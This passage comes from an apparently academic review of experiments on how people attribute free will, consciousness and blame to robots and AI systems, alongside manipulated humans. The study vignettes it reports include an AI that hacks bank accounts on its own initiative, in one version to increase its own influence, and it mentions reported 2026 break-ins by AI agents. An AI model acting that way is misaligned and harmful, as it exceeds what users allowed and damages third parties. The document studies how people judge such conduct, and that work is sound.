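In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to separate the capacities that Shepherd's story combined. Their first study analysed answers from 324 students. One group read about humanoid robots that learned from their interactions, another about humanoid robots preprogrammed with all the information they would need, and a third about humans. All three groups then read about the same behaviour. One individual cries out when a car door slams on a hand, another spills water on somebody and apologises, another frees a dog's trapped paw, and another hesitates between two breakfast cereals.

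Participants rated free will, moral responsibility and five kinds of mental capacity: basic emotions such as fear and happiness, social emotions such as guilt and pride (together with caring about oneself and others), conscious sensation, reasoning and reflection, and theory of mind. The theory of mind scale covered awareness of one's own thoughts, and the reasoning scale covered evaluating one's own behaviour, but self-awareness had no scale of its own.

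Participants gave the robots lower ratings than the humans on all seven scales, although both behaved the same way. The robots' averages were near the midpoint, which suggests uncertainty more than firm denial. Ratings did not differ detectably between robots that learned and robots that came preprogrammed. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that people picture any robot as preprogrammed and that a few sentences can't change this.

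Participants who said the robots had conscious experiences also gave them higher ratings for everything else, including reasoning. These participants had sorted themselves into a group, so in the second study the researchers randomly assigned 278 students to descriptions of robots that actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, or of robots that only appear to. Describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of free will by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, a borderline statistically significant effect. It did not reliably change ratings of moral responsibility, reasoning or theory of mind.

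A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the rise in free will ratings each capacity accounted for. The last column of the table is the product of the two published figures before it.

| Capacity | Rise when robots are described as conscious | Extra free will per point of this capacity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social emotions and caring | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
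| Conscious sensation | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The three contributions add up to nearly the whole effect. Sensation changed the most but had almost no connection with free will once the researchers adjusted for emotions.

Like Sripada's analysis of Bill and Dr. Z, this one assumes the order of the judgments. Someone who thinks that a robot has no free will may conclude that it cannot feel guilty, since guilt seems to involve having done something wrong. The analysis also left out reasoning, because the description had not changed how well participants thought the robots could reason, so it doesn't show that emotion matters more to free will than reasoning does. Both kinds of robot in the story could do everything that humans do, so the experiment did not test what happens when reasoning is missing. Nahmias and colleagues accept that people would probably attribute less free will to a human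 whose reasoning was severely impaired.

The effect is also far smaller than Shepherd's. This may be partly because he told readers that the unconscious machines do not consciously deliberate, which comes close to telling them that Sal made no choice. The students in the later study read nothing about deliberation.

### Caring about what one does

Nahmias and colleagues propose that people connect free will with feeling because a free agent has to care about what it does. For a choice to matter to someone, she must be able to feel satisfied or disappointed with the outcome, and probably to foresee those feelings when she chooses. A robot without feelings could compare its options, pick the best one and explain why, but the outcome would not matter to it. This proposal draws on P. F. Strawson, who grounded responsibility in feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. It also draws on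 Frankfurt's later work and on Sripada's 2016 theory that people are responsible for acts that express what they care about.

The experiment with three fertiliser robots is evidence that people don't think about blame in the same way as free will, since participants blamed the robot with something like emotions no more than the one that merely understood other people's minds. Similarly, in the second study of students, describing robots as conscious raised ratings of free will but not of moral responsibility. Perhaps people think that free will requires feeling but blame does not. Or the emotions in these stories may be too limited to matter, since associating distress with a low battery doesn't show that a robot cares about anybody's health.

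### A deterministic machine seems less conscious

In these studies, the experimenters changed what participants believed about consciousness and measured what they said about freedom. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) instead varied determinism and asked about consciousness. Their participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. In one version, its mechanisms are deterministic, so the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour. In the other, the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the machine probably has a conscious mental life.

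The average was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. Participants might have been reacting only to the statement's mention of conscious decisions, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a statement about colours and emotions alone. The averages were then 2.71 and 3.98.

Some participants in the first experiment read instead about scientists who understand the machine's mechanisms so well that they can usually predict its behaviour and often arrange situations to make it do what they want. Reading this version had no reliable effect on ratings of consciousness. A third experiment, with 300 people, tested both differences again and added statements about agency.

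| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Scientists can steer it | Scientists cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| It deliberates and makes choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| It knows right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| It has free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| It is morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

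Determinism reliably lowered all five ratings, although it lowered the consciousness rating much less than before. Steering reliably lowered only the ratings of choice and free will. No version of the machine reached the midpoint of 4 for free will or responsibility, so on average people did not see even the one that nobody can predict or steer as free.

To find out whether determinism affects perceived consciousness directly or through judgments about agency, Björnsson and Shepherd compared causal models of the answers, using the same kind of score that Björnsson had applied to the story of Bill. In the best models, the effect went through judgments about agency. Converted into odds in the usual way, the scores favour some such mediation over a purely direct effect by about 6 to 1, and favour leaving out the direct effect by only 3 or 4 to 1. This evidence is modest, and it doesn't identify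 which judgment mediates the effect. It could be a belief about free will, choice, moral knowledge or responsibility, and the scores can't show whether people infer moral knowledge from consciousness or the reverse. Björnsson and Shepherd also acknowledge that the statements may all measure one general impression of agency.

People may think of freedom and consciousness as belonging together in an agent, and so treat evidence against one as evidence against the other. It is also possible that a machine that always responds to the same input in the same way sounds primitive. Participants might then doubt that it is conscious for the same reason they would doubt that a vending machine is, without having any view about determinism and the mind.

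Determinism and conscious control separately affect how much free will people attribute to a human, at least. Shepherd (2017), in *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, gave 456 people a story about Mr. Q, who struggles not to shout obscenities when he is angry. The story varied in whether his universe was deterministic, whether he was conscious of the mechanisms that control his impulses, and whether he restrained himself or shouted. Ratings of his free will averaged 5.51 when his universe was indeterministic, his control was conscious and he restrained himself, and 2.88 when all three were reversed. Reversing only one gave averages between 4.61 and 4.76. Determinism therefore lowered the ratings even when the story stressed conscious control, which is hard to explain if people object to determinism only because they think it makes conscious thought irrelevant.

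### What people think about chatbots

These experiments used imaginary robots and predate the spread of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults had heard a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26 per cent in 2022. People who use a language model every day may not think of it the way they think of Sal.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). The average rating was 21.5, and about half of the participants gave 6 or less. While 43 per cent chose 1, the other 57 per cent allowed at least some possibility of consciousness and gave an average rating of about 37. In an earlier survey with the same question, from July 2023, the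 average was 25.6 and 33 per cent chose 1. The researchers attribute the drop in the average to differences between the samples and not to a change in opinion.

Clara Colombatto said of that earlier survey, in a University of Waterloo press release, that for most of the public AI consciousness is "already a reality". The figures support a much weaker claim, that most people do not rule it out. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports a small survey in which only 11 of 123 respondents called consciousness in AI completely unlikely. This result needs the same caution, because the paper counts everyone else as believing that AI could be conscious in some way, including those who chose the second-lowest of five points.

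None of these surveys asked whether ChatGPT has free will. The closest evidence comes from the survey in mid-2024, which also asked Americans to rate ChatGPT's abilities. Ten abilities connected with intelligence, among them choosing, deciding, planning and reasoning, averaged 59 out of 100, while ten connected with experience, such as guilt, fear, hope and pleasure, averaged 12. Participants who gave higher experience ratings also tended to think ChatGPT was more conscious, but intelligence ratings were less closely related to how conscious they thought it was. If Nahmias and colleagues are right about caring, most Americans would have denied that ChatGPT had free will, however intelligent they thought it was.

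These views may vary between users. Participants who often used companion apps such as Replika tended to think ChatGPT was more conscious, but using ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people were influenced less by how much a language model seemed to know than by whether it expressed emotion and reflected on itself. Companies can train a model to do more or less of both, so opinions about whether a chatbot could be free may change with how it talks.

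### Comparing a person with a machine

A study could give one group of readers the story of Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed to be selfish, and another group the story of a robot whose engineers programmed it in the same way. Readers might excuse the robot more readily because they think it has no feelings, whatever its history, so that result alone would not show that programming excuses machines more than people. The students who read about identical behaviour attributed less free will to robots than to humans, although nobody in the story had manipulated either.

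A better experiment would use four groups, describing a human and a machine each with and without the engineered history, and compare how much the history lowers each one's free will rating. For example, if manipulation lowered the human's rating from 6 to 4 and programming lowered the machine's from 3 to 2.5, the machine would have the lower rating, but its history would have made less difference. This comparison would still be hard to interpret, because a rating that is already low has little room to fall. The deterministic humanoid's free will rating was 1.96 on a scale that starts at 1.

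Experiments on machines also lack a natural control condition. Participants can easily imagine a Plum whom no neuroscientist has manipulated, but every robot has makers, and participants may assume a programmer when the story doesn't mention one.

Experimenters could try to remove the difference by telling readers that the machine is conscious. In the second study of students, however, reading that the robots actually experience emotions raised ratings of their basic emotions by only 0.59 points out of 7. Many readers evidently either did not believe it or already thought so. Readers may also think a machine less conscious if the story stresses that its programming determines what it does, as they did with the deterministic humanoid.

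This matters for the manipulation argument because Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed, whereas a machine that readers think has no feelings may fail a condition they apply to every agent. Compatibilists and incompatibilists could both excuse such a machine, but this would not show whether a person who feels and cares loses responsibility when someone else has chosen his values.

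## Does being programmed or trained excuse a machine?

Some people blame a robot's programmers instead of the robot because they think it only follows its program. Readers who excuse Plum may reason similarly, since someone else gave him his motive. If programming excuses a machine in this way, people should blame it less when it does what a human designed or ordered it to do than when it works out for itself what to do.

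Experimenters have hardly tested the most obvious contrast, between a machine that follows rules a programmer wrote and a trained AI, whose behaviour comes from machine learning and may surprise its developers. Nahmias and colleagues came closest by comparing robots that learn with preprogrammed robots. Participants rated the two much the same, but the most harmful thing the robots did was spill water on somebody. Experiments on serious harm have instead varied how autonomous the machine is, how much it understands, or who told it what to do.

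### Calling a machine autonomous

In the first study of Dawtry and Callan's *Hazardous machinery* (2023), 145 people each read eight short reports of accidents. In one, a sharp metal rod impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car factory. Either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving the rod. Each participant read four reports with each kind of label and rated from 1 to 7 whether the robot or machine caused the accident, was morally responsible for it and was to blame.

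Participants blamed the "robots" 0.29 points more than the "machines", and in a second study of 143 people the gap was 0.35. They also thought the robots had more agency (abilities such as self-control), but not more capacity to feel. In the first study, the difference in perceived agency accounted for roughly half the difference in blame, but Dawtry and Callan did not test whether blaming a robot leads people to see more agency in it. In a third study, participants blamed a more sophisticated military robot more than a less sophisticated one for a civilian's death.

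A third of a point is a small effect, but it came from the label alone, since the accidents were the same and the reports included nothing about what the machine had decided. According to Stuart and Kneer, Bigman and colleagues think a label might matter because ordinary people connect a robot's autonomy more with its mental capacities than with its independence from human guidance.

Earlier results are mixed. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed environmental factors. It also mentions a study in which participants held a partner more responsible if they saw less agency in it, whether the partner was a human, a computer or a robot.

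Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, varied autonomy for humans as well. Each of 3,315 Americans read about an offence in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The story described the agent as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". On a four-point scale, apparently scored from 0 to 3, responsibility ratings averaged 1.48 for the machines and 2.34 for the humans. Participants held autonomous agents only very slightly more responsible than supervised ones. Autonomy accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for 35 per cent. Supervision did not reliably excuse machines more than it excused humans.

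Predictability may matter too, but the evidence about blame is thin. In *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions*, a commentary on a theory of social robots, Franklin, Awad and colleagues (2023) argue that people hold a robot responsible when its user or programmer could not have predicted what it did. Björnsson and Shepherd's participants judged a humanoid less free if scientists could steer it, but not reliably less responsible.

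### An order to hack a bank

A machine described as "autonomous" may or may not have decided on the particular act for which people blame it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied whether the AI made that decision. In its stories, an AI system with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. One user, Henry Brown, wants money for a political campaign. In one version, he misuses the AI by telling it to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts" at the bank. In another, he asks only for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank. In a third, he only mentions his political projects and his need for funds, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence.

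Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated from 0 to 100 how much blame Henry and the AI deserved. In a later experiment, about 80 people read each of two versions that added the company that developed the AI. The table gives the average ratings.

| What happens | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks only for money | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
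| User asks for nothing | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, developer knew the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks only for money, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the cases without the developer, the AI received 27 points less blame when Henry ordered the hack than when it chose the method itself. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. Readers' blame therefore seems to depend on whether the AI or Henry decided to commit the crime, rather than rising in proportion to the AI's autonomy.

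But these versions change two things at once. When Henry orders the hack, he wants the crime, and the AI no longer has to choose it. The AI may get less blame because someone else intended the harm, as with Phillips and Shaw's famine workers, or because readers think the AI had no choice. Henry's rating of 49 when he asks for nothing is also puzzling, since he only talked about his plans. Readers may think anyone who uses a powerful system is responsible for what it does, or they may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

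Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles and gave the new stories to 160 other people. This time Henry hacks the bank himself. In one version, an AI that wants money for its own political campaign tells him to hack the bank. In the other, the AI tells him only to make money quickly, and he chooses the method.

| Who hacks the bank | Blame when free to choose the method | Blame when told to hack the bank |
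|---|---|---|
| The AI, on Henry's instruction | 74 | 47 |
| Henry, on the AI's instruction | 94 | 87 |

The explicit instruction reduced blame for the AI by 27 points but for Henry by only 7. Carro and Lagnado compared these conditions only in pairs, but their published figures allow a rough test of whether the instruction excuses the AI more. The difference between the two reductions is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It could partly reflect differences between the samples, which came from separate experiments and had average ages of 38 and 45.

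The most likely explanation is that an instruction affects a human and an AI differently. A man can ignore a chatbot that tells him to rob a bank, but people may assume that an AI has to do what its user tells it. If so, the instructed AI is more like the businessman in Murray and Lombrozo's story, whose coffee contained the pill, than like the instructed Henry. The pill and the instruction each lowered the rating by a quarter to a third of the scale, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

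### Does blaming the maker spare the machine?

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions that included one. When Henry ordered the hack, the developer had learned from testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. When Henry asked only for money, the developer had failed to test properly. Adding a developer did not reliably change blame for the AI in either case. When Henry asked only for money, adding a developer lowered his blame from 50 to 36, even though he also left the AI unsupervised in the version with the developer.

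Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans but not the AI. Their fifth experiment casts doubt on the claim about humans. Its story adds no developer or other human, but divides the AI into a language model that plans the hack and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. Blame for the Henry who asked only for money fell even further, to 28. Readers may spread blame more thinly when there are more agents to blame. Or the later participants, who were on average about eight years older than those in the original experiment, may have been more lenient towards users.

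The second half is better supported, but the samples were too small to exclude a moderate effect. Calculations from the published averages are compatible with the AI's blame rising by as much as 5 points or falling by as much as 15 when the developer skipped the tests.

Other experiments also suggest that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to divide. In Dawtry and Callan's research, participants blamed the manager directly responsible for safety at work equally whether the accident involved a "robot" or a "machine". In the third study, participants blamed the military robot more when it was more sophisticated, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation to a similar degree in both cases.

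Sometimes blame increases for both the machine and those behind it. Lima and colleagues also asked about others connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer. Participants held the machine's supervisor more responsible when the machine was supervised, but they held everyone else more responsible when it was autonomous. When the agent was human, they held both the supervisor and the employer more responsible if the agent was supervised. Dawtry and Callan describe a similar result for cars by Li and colleagues. When a car was autonomous, blame increased most for its manufacturer and the government, but people also blamed the car itself more than an ordinary car.

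Studies differ on whether people blame a human or an automated driver more when the two share control. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Awad and colleagues found people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in all the situations tested. Neither result by itself shows that blame passed from one driver to the other.

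Kneer and Stuart do claim to have found such a shift. In their fertiliser story, participants thought the farming company less reckless, and its use of the robot less wrong, when the robot was more sophisticated. They also blamed the company less, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart infer that people excuse a company somewhat if its robot is capable enough to take the blame. But participants were asked how much blame the company deserved "for having Jarvis manage the fields". Putting a robot that has no concept of pollution in charge of fertiliser is a worse decision than using one that understands the danger. Participants could therefore have judged the company by the quality of its own decision, without moving any blame to the robot.

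People who think about the developer seem to blame the machine less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) examined how participants explained their blame for an AI that decided which patients should get priority. Those who mentioned the developer or user blamed the AI less, and the developer slightly more, than those who mentioned neither. But participants chose what to mention, and someone who already thought the AI blameless would have had more reason to write about the people behind it. Carro and Lagnado's participants could not overlook the developer, and they blamed the AI about as much as before.

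Opinions about real chatbots are also divided. In a small user study of manipulative design in language models, *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants considered a case in which a model's reasoning is hidden from the user. Thirteen held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some suspected that companies use warnings about possible errors to deflect blame.

### When the machine cannot carry the blame

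Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a trained AI does harm that its makers and users neither intended nor could control, and the AI isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible. Nobody would then be to blame, though a person who did the same harm would be. John Danaher added a "retribution gap", the mismatch between people's desire to punish somebody and the absence of anyone who deserves it.

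Lima and colleagues' participants wanted to punish the machines to a moderate degree, averaging 1.42 on the same four-point scale. But on a five-point scale with zero as the midpoint, they disagreed that punishment would give a machine what retribution requires (−0.89) or deter it (−0.75). They agreed only that punishment might reform it (0.55). This fits the suggestion that people who blame a machine may be thinking more of correcting it than of Pereboom's basic desert. Some participants may have wanted punishment for other reasons, such as showing other people that the act was wrong.

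People's judgments don't leave much of a responsibility gap. Participants in Lima and colleagues' study held everyone connected with the machine responsible to some degree. Kneer and Stuart saw a possible gap with their simplest robot, which received much less blame than the others for an equally wrong act, but participants who read about that robot also judged the company more harshly. These findings don't show that the gap philosophers describe is imaginary, because philosophers are asking whether anyone *deserves* the blame that people assign.

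Courts face a version of this problem because an AI system can't be a defendant or pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore studied how people redistribute an AI's share of fault when they can no longer assign any to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

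Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants gave it some fault in about two fifths of the answers about the manuscript and the lost data, the two cases the researchers wrote so that the company contributed to the harm. In the other two cases, the figures were 16 and 10 per cent. Some participants therefore still faulted the AI when its company was involved. But the cases also differed in what the AI did, so the comparison can't show that the company's involvement made participants judge the AI more harshly.

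The participants' explanations show two ways of thinking about the AI. One participant gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another thought the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it, but gave it 35 per cent. How much fault participants gave the AI was almost unrelated to how much agency or feeling they saw in the AI systems they use themselves (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11).

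Where the AI's share went afterwards depends on how one measures it. Three participants each began by giving the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. The first then moved the AI's whole 15 to the company, which ended with 55. The second raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12 for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45, so the company's share fell.

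Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when any noticeable part of the AI's share goes to the victim or user instead of the company. By this standard, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI showed leakage. If proportional increases like the second participant's don't count, the number falls to 26 out of 95 (this excludes two answers that had blamed only the AI and so had no proportions to preserve).

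The lower figure better measures whether participants changed their minds about the victim or user. The shares had to add up to 100, so someone's share had to rise, and a juror who raises everyone's in proportion has kept the same view of how the humans compare. The higher figure still helps show whether participants treated programming as an excuse, because anyone who thought the AI's fault was really its maker's should have transferred all of it to the company, and most of these participants did not. Some may have distinguished the company that deploys an AI from the developers who trained it, whom the study did not let them blame separately.

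Nguyen and colleagues mention that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems in 2026, but none of their own cases resembles those incidents. Carro and Lagnado's story about an agent that hacked Zonda National Bank does, although they published it in March 2026, before the companies disclosed the break-ins. A search found no surveys of how the public divided blame for the real break-ins, so it is unclear whether people judge actual agents as they judge the one in the story.

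### A programmed machine and a programmed man

A search of the literature on manipulation cases, blame for robots and AI systems, and legal liability for AI also found no experiment that includes both a manipulated human and a trained machine. The closest are Lima and colleagues' comparison of supervised humans and machines, and Carro and Lagnado's exchange of roles. In both, somebody directs or oversees the agent, but nobody gives a human new values.

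Readers of the bank story blamed the AI less when the user wanted the hack, much as readers of the famine story were more lenient when the government wanted the raid. Adding a merely careless developer hardly changed the AI's blame. In both settings, agents seem to receive less blame when another party intends the act, but not when another party carelessly makes it possible. The similarity may have different causes, however, because Carro and Lagnado's user gives the AI an order, whereas the government only changes the workers' circumstances.

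It is less clear whether a designer's intention would have the same effect. Pereboom's neuroscientists and Cova's goddess determine what sort of person the agent is, in some versions long before the act. A comparable developer would train an AI in order to make it hack banks. Carro and Lagnado's developer only ignored a danger or failed to look for it, and the user who wanted the hack did not shape the AI's dispositions. Their results therefore concern people who use or neglect a machine more than people who design one to do wrong.

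A trained AI also resembles Plum in Case 2 more than it resembles Sally, because it has no character before its developers train it. By Mele's conditions, its training would therefore not excuse it. Readers gave the AI 74 points of blame for choosing to hack the bank, which is consistent with this, but the story leaves out how the AI came to be disposed to make such a choice.

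## How stable are these judgments across people, cultures and wordings?

The average blame rating of 74 points for an AI that chose to hack a bank comes from at most 56 readers of one story. Many other figures about manipulated people and machines also come from a single experiment, and a new sample, a translation or a reworded question might have produced different results.

### Repeating the experiments

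In 2018, 20 research teams from eight countries reported the results of repeating 40 experimental philosophy studies from 2003 to 2015. About 70 per cent of the replications succeeded. One success was a replication of an early study of free will by Shaun Nichols, though the effect size was 0.44 instead of the original 0.75, according to FORRT's *Folk Intuitions on Free Will*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. Replications often find smaller effects, because a small experiment is most likely to give a statistically significant result when chance has exaggerated the effect.

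Nichols's later suggestion, with Joshua Knobe, that emotion makes people blame determined agents has fared worse. In *Moral responsibility and free will*, the meta-analysis of 30 studies that Andow and Cova cite, Feltz and Cova (2014) concluded that emotional reactions make little difference to people's beliefs about free will. While they were working on it, Feltz, in *Calling for unpublished studies about free will, moral responsibility, and affect*, asked colleagues for unpublished experiments that described determinism and varied how emotional the story was. Researchers are less likely to publish an experiment that finds no effect, so a meta-analysis of published work alone would probably have overstated the effect of emotion.

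### Two killers in twenty countries

With one exception, earlier studies of this kind had used fairly small American samples. Hannikainen and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility*, surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Each participant read one of two stories. One was a version of Nichols and Knobe's, in which Bill kills his wife and three children in a deterministic universe. In the other, Martin is considering whether to kill a friend who is having an affair with his wife. Scientists have secretly implanted a chip in Martin's brain, which they will use to change his mind if he decides against the killing. He decides to do it on his own, and they never use the chip.

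Neither man could have avoided the killing. Martin is the source of his own decision, but the causes of Bill's decision go back to the beginning of his universe. Participants said whether the killer acted freely and rated his control, blame and deserved punishment from 1 to 7. The table gives the results for participants who passed a comprehension check.

| | Martin (unused chip) | Bill (deterministic universe) |
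|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control | 5.00 | 3.31 |
| Blame | 5.90 | 4.67 |
| Punishment | 5.98 | 5.04 |

On average, participants blamed both men, and many must have blamed Bill while denying that he acted freely. In nearly every country in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, participants judged Martin freer and more blameworthy than Bill. Those in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia assigned the two about equal blame and punishment. Asian participants blamed Martin less than people elsewhere did, and blamed Bill more than Europeans (by 0.81 points) and Middle Easterners (by 1.00 points) did.

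Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with research on how people explain behaviour, in which Westerners tend to mention a person's character and East Asians more often mention the situation. Someone who sees every act as a product of circumstances has less reason to distinguish Bill from Martin. This explains why the two ratings are close together, but not why Asian participants were harsher on Bill than Europeans were, because if circumstances excuse people, Bill has a better excuse than Martin.

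The regional difference matters for the manipulation argument because Pereboom thinks people excuse Plum for lacking ultimate control, which Bill also lacks. If many people in Asia give this lack little weight when they judge Bill, Pereboom's explanation may describe Western readers better than people in general. But Martin is not manipulated, since the scientists never interfere, so the survey tested judgments about determinism rather than manipulation across many cultures. None of the experiments on Plum, Sally or Dr. Z made a similar comparison.

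### Careful thinkers and extraverts

The same participants answered three puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, 100 machines need five minutes to make 100 widgets, but many people say 100. Participants who solved more puzzles were less inclined to say that Bill acted freely (a correlation of −0.16) or to blame him (−0.12). The link with judgments of freedom and control also held in Asia.

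These correlations may be only weak evidence that careful thought favours incompatibilism. They account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers, and they reversed among participants who had misunderstood the story. Those participants thought Bill's decision was not determined, and the better puzzle-solvers among them thought him freer. Perhaps reflective people draw the consequences of the story they think they are reading more consistently, which they could do without being right about responsibility.

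Personality has a small effect too, as Feltz's work on emotional stability suggested. In *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, Feltz and Cokely (2019) combined ten years of studies and found that extraverts are more likely to call determined agents free. The average correlation was about 0.22 for highly emotional acts such as murder and 0.09 for cases with little emotion, where the estimate was also compatible with no effect. In the 20-country survey, Bill had murdered his family, yet extraversion correlated at only 0.09 with judging him free and had no reliable connection with blame. Hannikainen and colleagues calculated that a researcher needs 782 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.10 at the usual standard of significance, whereas Woolfolk's team had 48 for the compliance drug case.

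### Free, responsible or deserving punishment

Changes in wording can have much larger effects than these. Björnsson notes that the share of people who hold determined agents responsible ranges from 14 to 89 per cent across two well-known studies. The table gives four of the changes he lists as contributing to such differences.

| More people attribute responsibility when | Share | Fewer do when | Share |
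|---|---|---|---|
| thoughts, desires and plans determine action | 87% | brain chemistry determines action | 41% |
| the question is about our own world | 89% | it is about an imagined world | 72% |
| it concerns a particular person's bad act | 79% | it concerns people in general | 52% |
| the same causes always have the same effects | 52% | each decision "has to happen" | 27% |

*Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility* (Figdor and Phelan, 2015) again found that judgments differed depending on whether decisions were explained by thoughts or by brain chemistry. Participants read that either psychologists or neuroscientists will soon work out exactly what causes our decisions. Ratings of free will, responsibility, blame and praise all averaged above the midpoint with psychologists and below it with neuroscientists, although nobody in the stories manipulated anyone. This is a problem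 for comparisons between Pereboom's cases, because Cases 1 and 2 involve neuroscientists and brain states, while Case 3 involves training by a community. Part of any leniency towards the first Plum may be a reaction to talk of brains. Sripada's story of Dr. Z avoids this problem because Dr. Z works by raising a child.

People also answer questions about free will and responsibility differently when the story is the same. Figdor and Phelan told 128 people that neuroscientists would fully explain our decisions without being able to predict them. Of those asked whether we could then decide of our own free will, 60 per cent said yes, compared with 84 per cent of those asked whether we should be held morally responsible. When 108 other people answered both questions, the gap remained, but most of it depended on which question came first.

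Figdor and Phelan conclude that ordinary people do not think responsibility requires free will, contrary to a long philosophical tradition. However, Figdor and Phelan asked participants whether we *should be held* responsible, and someone might say yes in the forward-looking sense while denying that anyone without free will deserves blame.

The gap appears for manipulated agents too. In Cova's pilot study, 65 per cent of readers agreed that the Bill whom Dr. Z had raised to kill did so of his own free will, while 75 per cent of the same readers agreed that he was morally responsible and 87 per cent that he deserved punishment. Average ratings were lower than for the Bill whom Dr. Z did not raise, by 1.87 points for free will, 1.65 for responsibility and 0.97 for punishment. A researcher who asked only about free will would have found an effect almost twice as large as one who asked only about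 punishment, and the punishment question is closer to basic desert. Taylor and Maranges found no such gap with Sally, so the pattern may depend on the story.

With good acts, many of Cova's participants took "responsible for saving Mrs. White" to mean that Bill had a duty to save her. Dr. Z's scheme hardly affects whether Bill had that duty, so these readers would give similar ratings with and without manipulation. That could make manipulation seem to matter less for good acts, which Cova predicted for a different reason. But the difference between good and bad acts also appeared in Study 1 when he asked about praise and credit, which people are unlikely to confuse with duty.

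People also differ in what they mean by "could have done otherwise". In a 2004 survey, 62 per cent of participants said that when they think "I could have chosen otherwise", they mean they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires. Only 35 per cent meant that they could have done so with everything exactly the same, which determinism rules out. In the preregistered studies reported in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves used deterministic stories which stressed that the agent could have done otherwise only if something had been different. Most people's answers then supported incompatibilism. Thomas Nadelhoffer had also worked on the early surveys in which most participants called Jeremy and other determined agents free, so a change of research team can't explain the new result.

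### Opinions about the real world

Feltz (2015), in *Experimental philosophy of actual and counterfactual free will intuitions*, found that people's general beliefs about free will are a poor guide to how they judge Plum. In his first experiment, 106 people completed a standard questionnaire about free will in the actual world and judged an imaginary person whose act was determined. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.13. In four more experiments, the correlations between judgments about the real world and about determined or fated acts were between 0.22 and 0.35. Even at 0.35, one set of answers accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

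Imprecise questions weaken correlations, so the true connection may be somewhat closer. But Feltz also found that average judgments differed between the two kinds of case, and that this difference was much larger than the relation between them. Evidence that most people believe in free will is therefore a poor guide to how they would judge Plum.

### Who remains after the checks

Many experimenters recruit participants online for small payments. Figdor and Phelan, for example, paid between 20 and 50 cents. These participants have little reason to read slowly, so researchers add comprehension and attention checks, which often exclude a quarter of the sample or more.

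These losses can create a difference between groups that the stories did not cause, as may have happened in the study of Katie. Suppose 100 people read a deterministic story and 100 read an indeterministic one, and determinism affects nobody's rating. In each group, 70 people rate the killer's blame at 6 and 30 rate it at 2, so both averages are 4.8. Thirty readers of the deterministic story then get a question about it wrong because they cannot believe that the killer's decision was fixed. If all 30 had rated his blame at 6, excluding them leaves 40 sixes and 30 twos, which average about 4.3. The researcher will report that determinism reduces blame by about half a point.

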